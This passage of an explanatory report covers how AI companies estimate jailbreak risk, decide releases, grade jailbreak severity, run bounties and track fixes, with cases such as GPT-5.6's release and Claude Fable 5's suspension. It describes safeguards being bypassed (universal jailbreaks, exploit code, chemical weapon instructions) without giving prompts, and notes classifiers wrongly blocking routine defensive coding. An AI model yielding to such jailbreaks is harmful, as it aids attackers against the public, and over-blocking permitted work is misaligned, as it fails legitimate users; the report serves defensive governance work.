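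| Success rates in all three groups | Half to one and a half times the original guesses | 8 to 17 |

The first three inputs affect the estimate most, and red teaming measures none of them. The estimate can't reliably show whether the figure for this model is above or below 15 deaths.

The estimate works much better for comparing the company's options, because the largest uncertainties affect every option by the same factor and cancel out. Fixing the jailbreak in 10 days instead of 60 halves the expected harm whether 50 people would try or 800, and whether an attack would kill 200 people or 5,000. Halving everyone's success rate reduces the expected harm by about 40%. A company that currently takes two months to fix a jailbreak should probably spend its next million dollars on responding faster.

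The example also assumes that people who failed earlier in the year don't come back. If the jailbreak appears at the end of June, about 90 people have already tried and failed. If they all hear about it and return, about 95 extra people get through instead of 5, even with a 10-day fix, and the expected harm rises to about 57 deaths. But many of them might never hear of it, and 10 days of answers may not be enough for a project that takes months.

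### Objections to the estimate

Nobody knows how many people would try to misuse an AI model, and surveys are unlikely to reveal the number because people who intend misuse are unlikely to answer them. The safety case acknowledges that its risk model is "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but argues that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That seems right, because a company has to decide whether to release the AI model even if it makes no estimate.

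Reviewers can also work backwards from the threshold. With a 10-day fix and the other inputs unchanged, the invented model stays below its threshold if fewer than about 240 people a year would try. A reviewer who has no idea of the true number may still be able to judge whether it could plausibly be as high as 240.

To deal with the uncertainty in its estimate, a company would do better to use realistic inputs and add one safety margin at the end than to choose pessimistic numbers throughout. When every input is pessimistic, the exaggerations multiply, and the researchers worry about estimates that end up "crying wolf". A company that has to ignore its own estimate to release anything will soon stop taking it seriously.

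Averages are also a poor guide to very rare disasters. In the invented example, the model leads to one attack about every 80 years. Five years without an attack would not be reassuring, because that would be more likely than not even if the true risk were ten times higher. Suppose also that the experts had overlooked a one-in-a-thousand chance that an attack would start a pandemic that killed ten million people. Including it raises the average attack from 1,000 deaths to about 11,000 and the expected harm from 12.5 deaths a year to about 137, so this one unlikely scenario accounts for most of the total.

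The company can partly address this by setting a second limit, on the probability of the very worst outcomes. The safety case allows any measure of harm, so it could include one. But the estimate of that probability would be even more of a guess, which is a good reason to treat a narrow pass as a fail when a pandemic is possible.

The hardest objection to answer is that the developer chooses the inputs, hires the experts, and makes money if the model passes. OpenAI says its public account of GPT-5.6's safeguards summarizes an internal report, which informed the company's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. The public account leaves out details that could help attackers, which is reasonable but means that outsiders can't check the full argument.

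Outsiders can check more when they work inside the company. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has given staff from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. But this access doesn't let them block a release, and an evaluator who disagrees with one may only be able to say so. The safety case requires that testers own no shares in the developer. The same rule would make sense for whoever signs the release, though the company might struggle to find an executive who owns none.

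### Four possible decisions

After testing a model, an AI company has options similar to those of a bookshop that has tested its chatbot. The bookshop could open the chatbot to everyone, open it but have it discuss endings only with literature teachers, invite twenty regular customers to try it first, or keep it switched off until it works better.

| Decision | Effect on the estimate | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
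|---|---|---|---|
| General release | None | The risk is comfortably below the threshold | Anyone can use a jailbreak that the testers missed |
| Release with sensitive uses reserved for vetted users | Other people get less dangerous help, unless a jailbreak defeats the restriction | Known professionals need the same abilities that attackers want | Honest users without vetting lose out |
| Limited preview | Far fewer potential misusers | The company needs evidence from real use | The people it most needs to worry about aren't invited |
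| Delay | No harm from this model until release, and less afterwards if the safeguards improve | The company knows what is wrong and how to fix it | Defenders and other honest users wait too |

A preview is a good way to find out whether safeguards interfere with ordinary work. The bookshop's twenty regulars would soon complain if the chatbot refused to discuss epilogues. But none of them runs a website that publishes endings, so the shop would learn little about jailbreaks. An AI company will also learn little about jailbreaks from a preview unless its red team keeps working throughout it.

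Most of the value of a delay comes from what the company does during it. In the worked example, a month's delay by itself avoids about one expected death, while halving everyone's success rate would avoid about five in every later year. A delay without a stated condition for ending it mostly postpones the decision.

Because the company hosts the model, it can also reverse a release, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed. This makes releasing a hosted model less risky than publishing its weights, though the company can't take back answers that attackers have already saved.

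### Why OpenAI released GPT-5.6

OpenAI used two of these options on GPT-5.6 in quick succession. *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI began a limited preview for a small group of vetted partners on June 26, 2026, at the US government's request. OpenAI told the government who the partners were. It also argued that such a process shouldn't become the default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders.

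Thirteen days later, OpenAI released the models to everyone, with the most sensitive uses reserved for vetted people and organisations. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the first leading American model to undergo federal review before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran the review, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made "many changes" during the talks. If any of those changes affected the safeguards, outside testers had very little time with the final version.

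By launch, OpenAI knew that the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round and expected to find more. One of several reasons OpenAI gave for going ahead was that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, with barriers at each, so a jailbreak alone isn't enough. Another was that it would keep testing and fix new jailbreaks as people reported them. Both are claims about reducing harm and would fit easily into a safety case.

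On cybersecurity, OpenAI argued differently, mainly by weighing harm against benefit. It found GPT-5.6 better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. In its tests, the models couldn't carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by themselves. When OpenAI tested Sol on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it didn't produce a full working exploit without help. OpenAI concluded that broad access would help defenders more than attackers, but added that this opportunity might shrink as models get better at attacking.

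Outside evidence supports part of this. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6*, Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, found Sol about as good as GPT-5.5 or slightly better. Sol solved only 19 of the 197 challenges in Irregular's hardest set and still struggled against well-defended targets. If GPT-5.5 was already on sale, releasing Sol gave attackers little that was new. But if a company compares each model only with the last one, many small increases in capability can add up to a large one.

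During the preview, Mowshowitz guessed that OpenAI's layered safeguards were robust enough in practice for the time being. Mowshowitz thought a fast release would probably make the world safer from cyberattacks if the classifiers could tell defence from attack. Mowshowitz also suggested that OpenAI might be trying hard to avoid rating its models Critical. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September, which makes that suspicion less plausible.

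Callahan (2026) judges the release more harshly, objecting in *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit* that OpenAI released the model "anyway" after the institute's findings. (The byline calls Callahan a "Forkast mind", which suggests that an AI wrote the article.) Callahan argues that a weakness in GPT-5.6 spreads to every product other companies build on it. That concern is fair, but OpenAI's classifiers still monitor the traffic from those products, and a fix on OpenAI's servers reaches all of them at once.

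The most serious problem with the defenders' argument is that OpenAI already had another way to help defenders. If vetted security teams get the most useful abilities through a special programme, the benefits to everyone else have to justify the general release. OpenAI answers that ordinary users also do security work. They debug code, look for flaws in their own software and learn how attacks work, and most of them would never apply for vetting. There are many such users, so the benefit could well be large, but OpenAI didn't estimate it.

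It didn't publish an estimate of the harm either. OpenAI says that an attacker should need "considerable time and effort" to find a universal jailbreak, but the institute often found one in hours, though with much better access. The argument about well-defended targets also doesn't apply to a small business with an old server, even though OpenAI's own threat model includes the people who would attack it.

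On the public evidence, the release was defensible, mainly because the model was limited as an attacker and added little to what GPT-5.5 could already do. The safeguards alone would not have justified it. Most of this reasoning would not apply to a model that could break into a bank's computer systems unaided.

### Why Anthropic paused its releases

In November 2026, Anthropic made the opposite decision about its own models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, and delayed some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson quotes his explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

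At the same time, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident or concern led to this delay. The separate pause on releases depends on a condition instead of a date, which is the better way to set a pause.

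Anthropic's reasoning fits the safety case well. Even if classifiers stop the same share of attackers as before, the expected harm rises when the model becomes more useful to those who get through. If a new model is three times as useful to an attacker, the safeguards have to let through a third as many attackers to keep the risk the same. A company that checks only whether its safeguards are as good as last year's will miss this increase in risk.

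The pause is also a rare example of a leading company holding back products because it found its own safeguards inadequate. But Amodei doesn't say in his statement what the standard is, how far short of it the classifiers fell, or who will decide that they have improved enough. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Anthropic ends the pause because it has met the standard or because it has lost patience.

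A company might also announce a pause for other reasons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the announcement came amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates, and that Anthropic's shares, which had been listed for less than two weeks, rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors may punish caution less than executives fear.

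In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small", though never zero. Critics mostly objected to this wider plan. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for what is coming, but accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. Neither criticism gives a reason to end the pause early.

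OpenAI's release and Anthropic's pause don't contradict each other, because the companies were judging different models almost five months apart. Both accepted that some risk would remain. Anthropic's decision is easier to defend on safety grounds, because a mistaken release could kill people, which is worse than losing time and money to an unnecessary delay. But delay can also be unsafe. If OpenAI was right about defenders, every month GPT-5.6 stayed in preview would have left flaws in place that its users could have fixed.

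### What to ask before signing

A reviewer with an afternoon to read the company's evidence can't repeat the tests, but can ask the people who ran them difficult questions.

- Did the testers attack the exact system that goes on sale? If a configuration problem got in the way, as it did with GPT-5.5, a short delay to repeat the test is almost always worth it.
- How long did the testers search after their last discovery?
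- What do the testers themselves expect to find next, and how soon? The reviewer should hear this from them directly and not from a summary by the launch team.
- Which input would reverse the decision if it were wrong by a factor of ten, and who chose it? There will nearly always be at least one.
- What is the worst outcome that the average leaves out?
- When did the company last fix a universal jailbreak, and how many days did it take from the first misuse, as opposed to the first report? Someone should also have the authority to restrict the model on a Sunday night without calling a meeting.
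- What would the public gain from this release that it wouldn't gain from vetted access alone? If the answer is mostly revenue, the company should say so.
- If the company prefers to delay, what result would end the delay?
- What test result would have stopped the release? If nobody can name one, the company had already made its decision before the testing began, and the reviewer shouldn't sign.

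## Testing and responding after release

Approval for release covers one version of a system, tested against the attacks known at the time. If the bookshop's chatbot passed its tests in March, by June the shop may have extended it to discuss films and loosened a filter that annoyed people, and a customer may have started posting ways around its rules.

### Why the approval expires

Suppose a model has met the invented standard for biological weapons. By the rule of three, its 2,600 hours of testing are consistent with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 870 hours of similar searching. At that rate, outsiders who spend 5,000 hours a month attacking the released model could find almost six in the first month. They will probably find fewer because they have worse access, but their total hours will keep growing after the testing ends.

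Attackers also teach each other to jailbreak models. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to do this, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their attacks.

The company can also make a model more capable without retraining it, by giving it a web browser or letting it work for longer. A jailbreak that used to make the model write harmful advice might then make it carry the advice out. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the same jailbreak poses a completely different risk in a customer service chatbot than in a model that can operate a company's live systems.

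### The work that continues

Automated red teaming is the easiest kind of testing to repeat, since a company can run it overnight whenever it changes a classifier. Outside testers should come back regularly too.

A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report, brings in people the company would not have thought to hire. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of biological questions. Accepted participants can attack a free copy of the company's latest model, with its current classifiers, year-round.

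The reward has to be competitive with what a jailbreak would sell for elsewhere. In the earlier example, someone could sell one to 500 people for $20,000 in total. Anthropic decides at its "sole criteria and discretion" how much a report earns. A researcher who sees only a 40% chance of getting the full $35,000, and otherwise expects nothing, would value the bounty at $14,000, which is less than the $20,000 from selling the jailbreak. Most researchers would never sell to criminals, but the bounty matters most for attracting the few who might.

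Only monitoring of real use can show what attackers are doing, and monitoring requires records. Anthropic keeps customers' data from its Fable model for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, although its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this policy hurts its relationship with customers. If Anthropic discovers a jailbreak 45 days after someone first used it, the records from the first 15 days may be gone.

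Someone then has to grade each jailbreak by severity, because a team with many reports can't treat them all as emergencies. For a serious jailbreak, a narrow block within hours gives the team time to develop a broader fix. The person who found the jailbreak should test both the block and the fix, and the company should warn other developers whose models may have the same weakness. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government had to do much of this in public, without having agreed on how to grade jailbreaks.

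### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both are the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was generally available, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a letter that Reuters saw, reports that officials feared that military intelligence in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

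The order came after the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

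Some American organisations regained access to Mythos on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable came back on July 1, about 19 days after it went offline. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

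Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When a request is blocked, the user is notified and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If as many as 1% of attempts got through, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 70 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, though Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Like OpenAI's 0% for its own best attack on GPT-5.6, the 99% figure covers only one technique. The new classifier also interrupts routine coding and debugging more often.

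### What remains disputed

Anthropic and the government disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic calls it narrow and says it gave no access to the abilities that make Mythos dangerous. The administration said a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS.

Anthropic privately showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who helped write the international standards for reporting software flaws. She doubts that the reported behaviour was a jailbreak. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes it as ordinary defensive work, which Anthropic couldn't block without making the model worse at repairing software. If she is right, the new classifier mostly hinders people who fix software. After Fable returned,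 she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic had a fair chance to act before the government did. CNAS says the government intervened when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable the model. Anthropic says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday without specific details, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

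At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and hadn't needed review by other agencies. S&P Global (2026) reported that he wouldn't confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether security was the real motive, given the administration's open hostility to Anthropic. Export lawyers cited by Dawn questioned the order because users reach a hosted model remotely, and they say export rules don't control remote access.

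It is also unclear how well Fable resisted other attacks. Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, both when it suspended the model and when it restored it. But CNAS notes that Anthropic's model card described a jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute developed within hours and extended to long tasks within days. Both statements can be true if that jailbreak worked on only a narrow range of requests. A well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have broken Fable, but Resilient Cyber treats his claim as an allegation.

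On the public evidence, switching off the model was a disproportionate response to the Amazon report. The best evidence is that a much weaker model could write the same exploit, although Anthropic did that testing itself. The government hasn't published its evaluation, and only Anthropic has reported the American testing centre's opinion that Fable's safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". CNAS says that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model, so officials may have known about something worse.

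### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic drafted a scale for grading jailbreaks in cybersecurity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published it when Fable returned. A reviewer scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets and kinds of attack it works on. If it works on only a single flaw, it scores zero.
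- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could get hold of it. A published jailbreak gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter is keeping secret gets zero.

The total gives a level from 0 to 4. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0, however easy it is to use.

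| Level | Roughly what it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-0, Informational | Nothing an attacker couldn't already do | A database attack that common tutorials explain |
| CJS-1, Low | A small gain that is narrow or hard to use | Hints that save an expert an hour on one type of flaw |
| CJS-2, Medium | A useful gain, held back by narrowness, effort or secrecy | Working attacks on one type of software, after many tries |
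| CJS-3, High | A large gain with few obstacles left | The same attacks from a published method that works at once |
| CJS-4, Critical | Expert help with many kinds of attack, easy to get and use | A public prompt that disables the safeguards for many offensive tasks |

The examples at the top and bottom come from *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026). The three in the middle are invented and show only the general order.

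Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means four, a Critical jailbreak is 64 times as serious as a Low one. Adding points on a scale like this amounts to multiplying the quantities they represent. This is appropriate because the harm is roughly how much the jailbreak helps with each task, times the number of tasks, times the number of people who can use it. It also explains the special rule for capability gain, since a jailbreak that provides no useful help does no harm, however many people can use it.

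Suppose a researcher privately reports a jailbreak that gets a hosted model to write working attacks on one common type of web software. The attacks worked on 12 of the 15 programs the researcher tried, and no other public model could attack any of them. Two weeks later, somebody else publishes a simpler version of the jailbreak.

| Axis | Private report | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Fairly high, since it saves a specialist several days per target | The same |
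| Breadth | Middling, with many targets but one type of flaw | The same |
| Ease of weaponization | Low, since it takes skilled prompting and about 30 tries | High, since it works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Zero | Full score |
| Plausible level | Medium | High |

The three failures reduce the capability gain only if it takes an expert to tell the working attacks from the broken ones. A reviewer can raise the final level above the calculated one but can't lower it. If the developer expects a fix to take months, for example, it could treat the published jailbreak as Critical.

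Suppose that a year later several widely available models can write the same attacks. The jailbreak then provides no capability gain, so it drops to level 0 even though no one has fixed it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that discovered the flaw then would have helped attackers a great deal, but the same discovery would not help them today because every scanner detects it.

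This rule is sensible, but it is also convenient for Anthropic. Under it, the Amazon report gets a level at or near 0 if Anthropic's tests of other models are right. Anthropic also published the scale after the argument had begun. Another problem is that one careless competitor can lower the severity level of everyone else's jailbreaks.

Resilient Cyber's broader worry about jailbreak scores comes from how companies have used CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. CVSS doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected system, and the US cybersecurity agency has stopped using it to set repair deadlines. A jailbreak score has similar gaps. Resilient Cyber would also prefer an independent body to run the scale, because companies that grade flaws in their own products have an interest in low scores.

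CNAS suggests slightly different axes, including "depth", which is whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a conversation or a long independent task. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth, but it should, because the most worrying jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 were those that kept working through long tasks.

### Where to report a jailbreak

A researcher who finds a jailbreak may need to report it to five companies, each with different rules. The entries for all except Anthropic describe the rules as of August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

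| Company | Route for outsiders | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A bounty for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons | The researcher must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement covering everything |
| Anthropic | The biology bounty, a public form for universal biological jailbreaks, and a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | The bounty requires a confidentiality agreement; the cyber programme doesn't, but it pays nothing |
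| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form inside the product | The vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | An email address | The bounty excludes problems with the model itself |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Its vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks |

Rich Barton-Cooper, who works for the AI safety research programme MATS, wrote to the SpaceXAI address in October 2025. The message described a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but the only reply was automatic.

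Google's buttons let users mark an answer as unsafe but not explain how they got it. The legal form states that submitting it doesn't guarantee action.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that outside the bounties, researchers have no safe way to report a jailbreak for biological or similar weapons. That is slightly too strong for Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal biological jailbreaks. Still, someone with a chemical weapons jailbreak that works on four companies' models would have difficulty reporting it.

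### Confidentiality and self-grading

Anthropic's bounty program forbids participants to reveal any jailbreak without the company's consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's nondisclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a working jailbreak before the company has fixed it could get people hurt. But they object that these restrictions never expire and may stop a researcher from telling a second company whose model has the same weakness. The restrictions also keep the public from learning how often safeguards fail and how long repairs take.

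Some of these restrictions are easier to justify than others. A participant who published Anthropic's test questions would ruin them for later tests, and details of the classifiers would help attackers. Publishing a jailbreak can be dangerous even after it is fixed, because close variants often still work. These risks don't justify hiding that a jailbreak existed, how severe it was, or how long the company took to block it. Anthropic's cyber programme suggests that the restrictions can be looser. It lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies at any time.

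Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that companies grade the reports themselves, usually by rules that researchers can't see. A company that advertises how well its model survived testing has a reason to decide that a jailbreak wasn't universal. But the company knows its own system best, and outsiders can exaggerate too, especially when money depends on the grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest publishing the rules and letting an independent expert hear appeals, which would deal with both problems.

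Google says it has no jailbreak programme because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that a developer can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. The *Rapid Response* experiments support this claim for attacks that resemble the examples, though Google is right that no quick fix makes a model robust in general. But a slow fix is a poor reason not to want reports of jailbreaks, because a developer should want to know where its safeguards fail even if repairing them will take a long time.

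Companies may also ignore reports because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave raise this possibility but don't show that it explains why any particular company didn't reply, and outsiders couldn't tell this motive from a backlog of messages.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave both have a stake in the argument. Barton-Cooper has had reports ignored, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. The bounties' published rules support most of what they say about confidentiality, but their account of how companies treat researchers relies more on their own experience.

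### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Since 1988, people who find software flaws have been able to report them to a neutral body, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. It tells every affected company and publishes an advisory once they have fixed the problem, so no single company can suppress the report.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar body for jailbreaks. It would check who is submitting, grade each report by one shared standard, and warn all affected companies and the relevant government agencies at the same time. The companies would have a limited period to fix the jailbreak. The researcher could then describe it publicly and collect a reward that the companies jointly funded. The body would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

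FLARE-AI is an early step towards this. Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released it in July 2026 as an open-source tool that sends reports about AI models into the CERT center's existing process. A researcher whose email to a developer goes unanswered can use it to report the problem, but it can't make the developer respond.

CNAS proposes that two US government agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, collect new jailbreaks, reproduce them on different companies' models and assess their severity. The government could compel attention more easily than a nonprofit, and a standing process might have prevented the improvisation over Fable. But foreign researchers may not want to send their best work to an intelligence agency, and the government could be judging the failures of a company it is quarrelling with. An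 independent body that informs governments seems better.

Any clearing house would face two difficulties that matter less for ordinary software. First, its collection of working jailbreaks would be a target for criminals and spies. Second, it would be hard to decide when a jailbreak counts as fixed, because it may keep returning in new wording, while a software patch usually closes a particular hole. Since a complete fix may never come, the clearing house could publish the general finding, without the prompts, after a fixed time.

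### Four things to measure

Suppose someone starts misusing a jailbreak on May 1. Monitoring misses it, a researcher reports it on May 10, the company blocks it on May 13, and the researcher confirms the fix on May 15. The *time to detect* is nine days, and the *time to fix*, measured from the report to the confirmation, is five. A company that counts only from the report to its first block would announce three days, although attackers could use the jailbreak for at least twelve.

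Average fix times can hide the cases that matter most. If a company fixes nine jailbreaks in a day each and the tenth in 60 days, its median is one day and its mean is about seven. The tenth jailbreak accounts for almost 90% of the days on which an attacker could have used one. Companies should also publish their longest fix time, at least for jailbreaks graded High or Critical.

The time to detect also leaves out jailbreaks that nobody detected. One check is to count how many of the jailbreaks that outsiders reported after someone had used them had already been flagged by the monitoring. If it had flagged only three out of ten, it is probably missing many others. A second check is to run unannounced drills in which testers misuse the model from ordinary accounts.

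*Recurrence* is the share of fixed jailbreaks that work again within, say, 90 days, in their original form or as close variants. A company should always report it alongside the time to fix, because the fastest way to fix a jailbreak is to block its exact wording, which can leave close variants working.

Measuring *attacker effort* requires a similar team with similar access each time. Otherwise, the figure will mostly reflect who was available. If the hours needed to find a universal jailbreak go from 40 to 90 to 30 over three quarters, the drop to 30 should be explained even if every jailbreak was fixed the day it was reported. The attackers may have better tools, or an update may have weakened a safeguard.

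### When to reopen the decision

A company should write down in advance which events will make it reconsider a release, for the same reason that it sets its standard before testing. The numbers below are invented, and several come from the earlier biological example.

| What has changed | Example trigger | What the company must reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' methods | Testers find a universal jailbreak in under 250 hours | Whether the expected attackers could now afford one |
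| Speed of repair | A fix takes 25 days when the approval assumed 20 | The estimate of expected harm |
| Quality of repair | A third variant of one jailbreak appears within 90 days | Whether to redesign the safeguard |
| The product | The model gains a tool that can act on other computers | Every test done without that tool |
| The safeguards | Someone loosens a classifier to reduce false alarms | Whether the old test results still apply |
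| The model's abilities | Its score on a hacking test rises from 40% to 60% with safeguards off | How much damage a jailbreak could do |
| Monitoring | Staff catch fewer than nine of ten drills within a day | Whether account bans stop anyone |
| Vetted access | A trusted user's account turns up for sale | Who can get the restricted help |
| Real harm | Investigators link an attack to the model's answers | The whole approval |
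| Other models | Three public models give the same help freely | Whether the restrictions are still worth their cost |
| Time | Six months pass | Anything the other triggers missed |

A company that reopens the decision can first take steps short of switching the model off. It can send risky requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic now does with Fable, or limit the most dangerous uses to vetted people. It should build and test these measures before it needs them. In June, Anthropic had no way to cut off only the users the order covered.

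For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. That team also needs the authority to restrict the model as soon as it confirms a Critical jailbreak, with executives debating the decision afterward.
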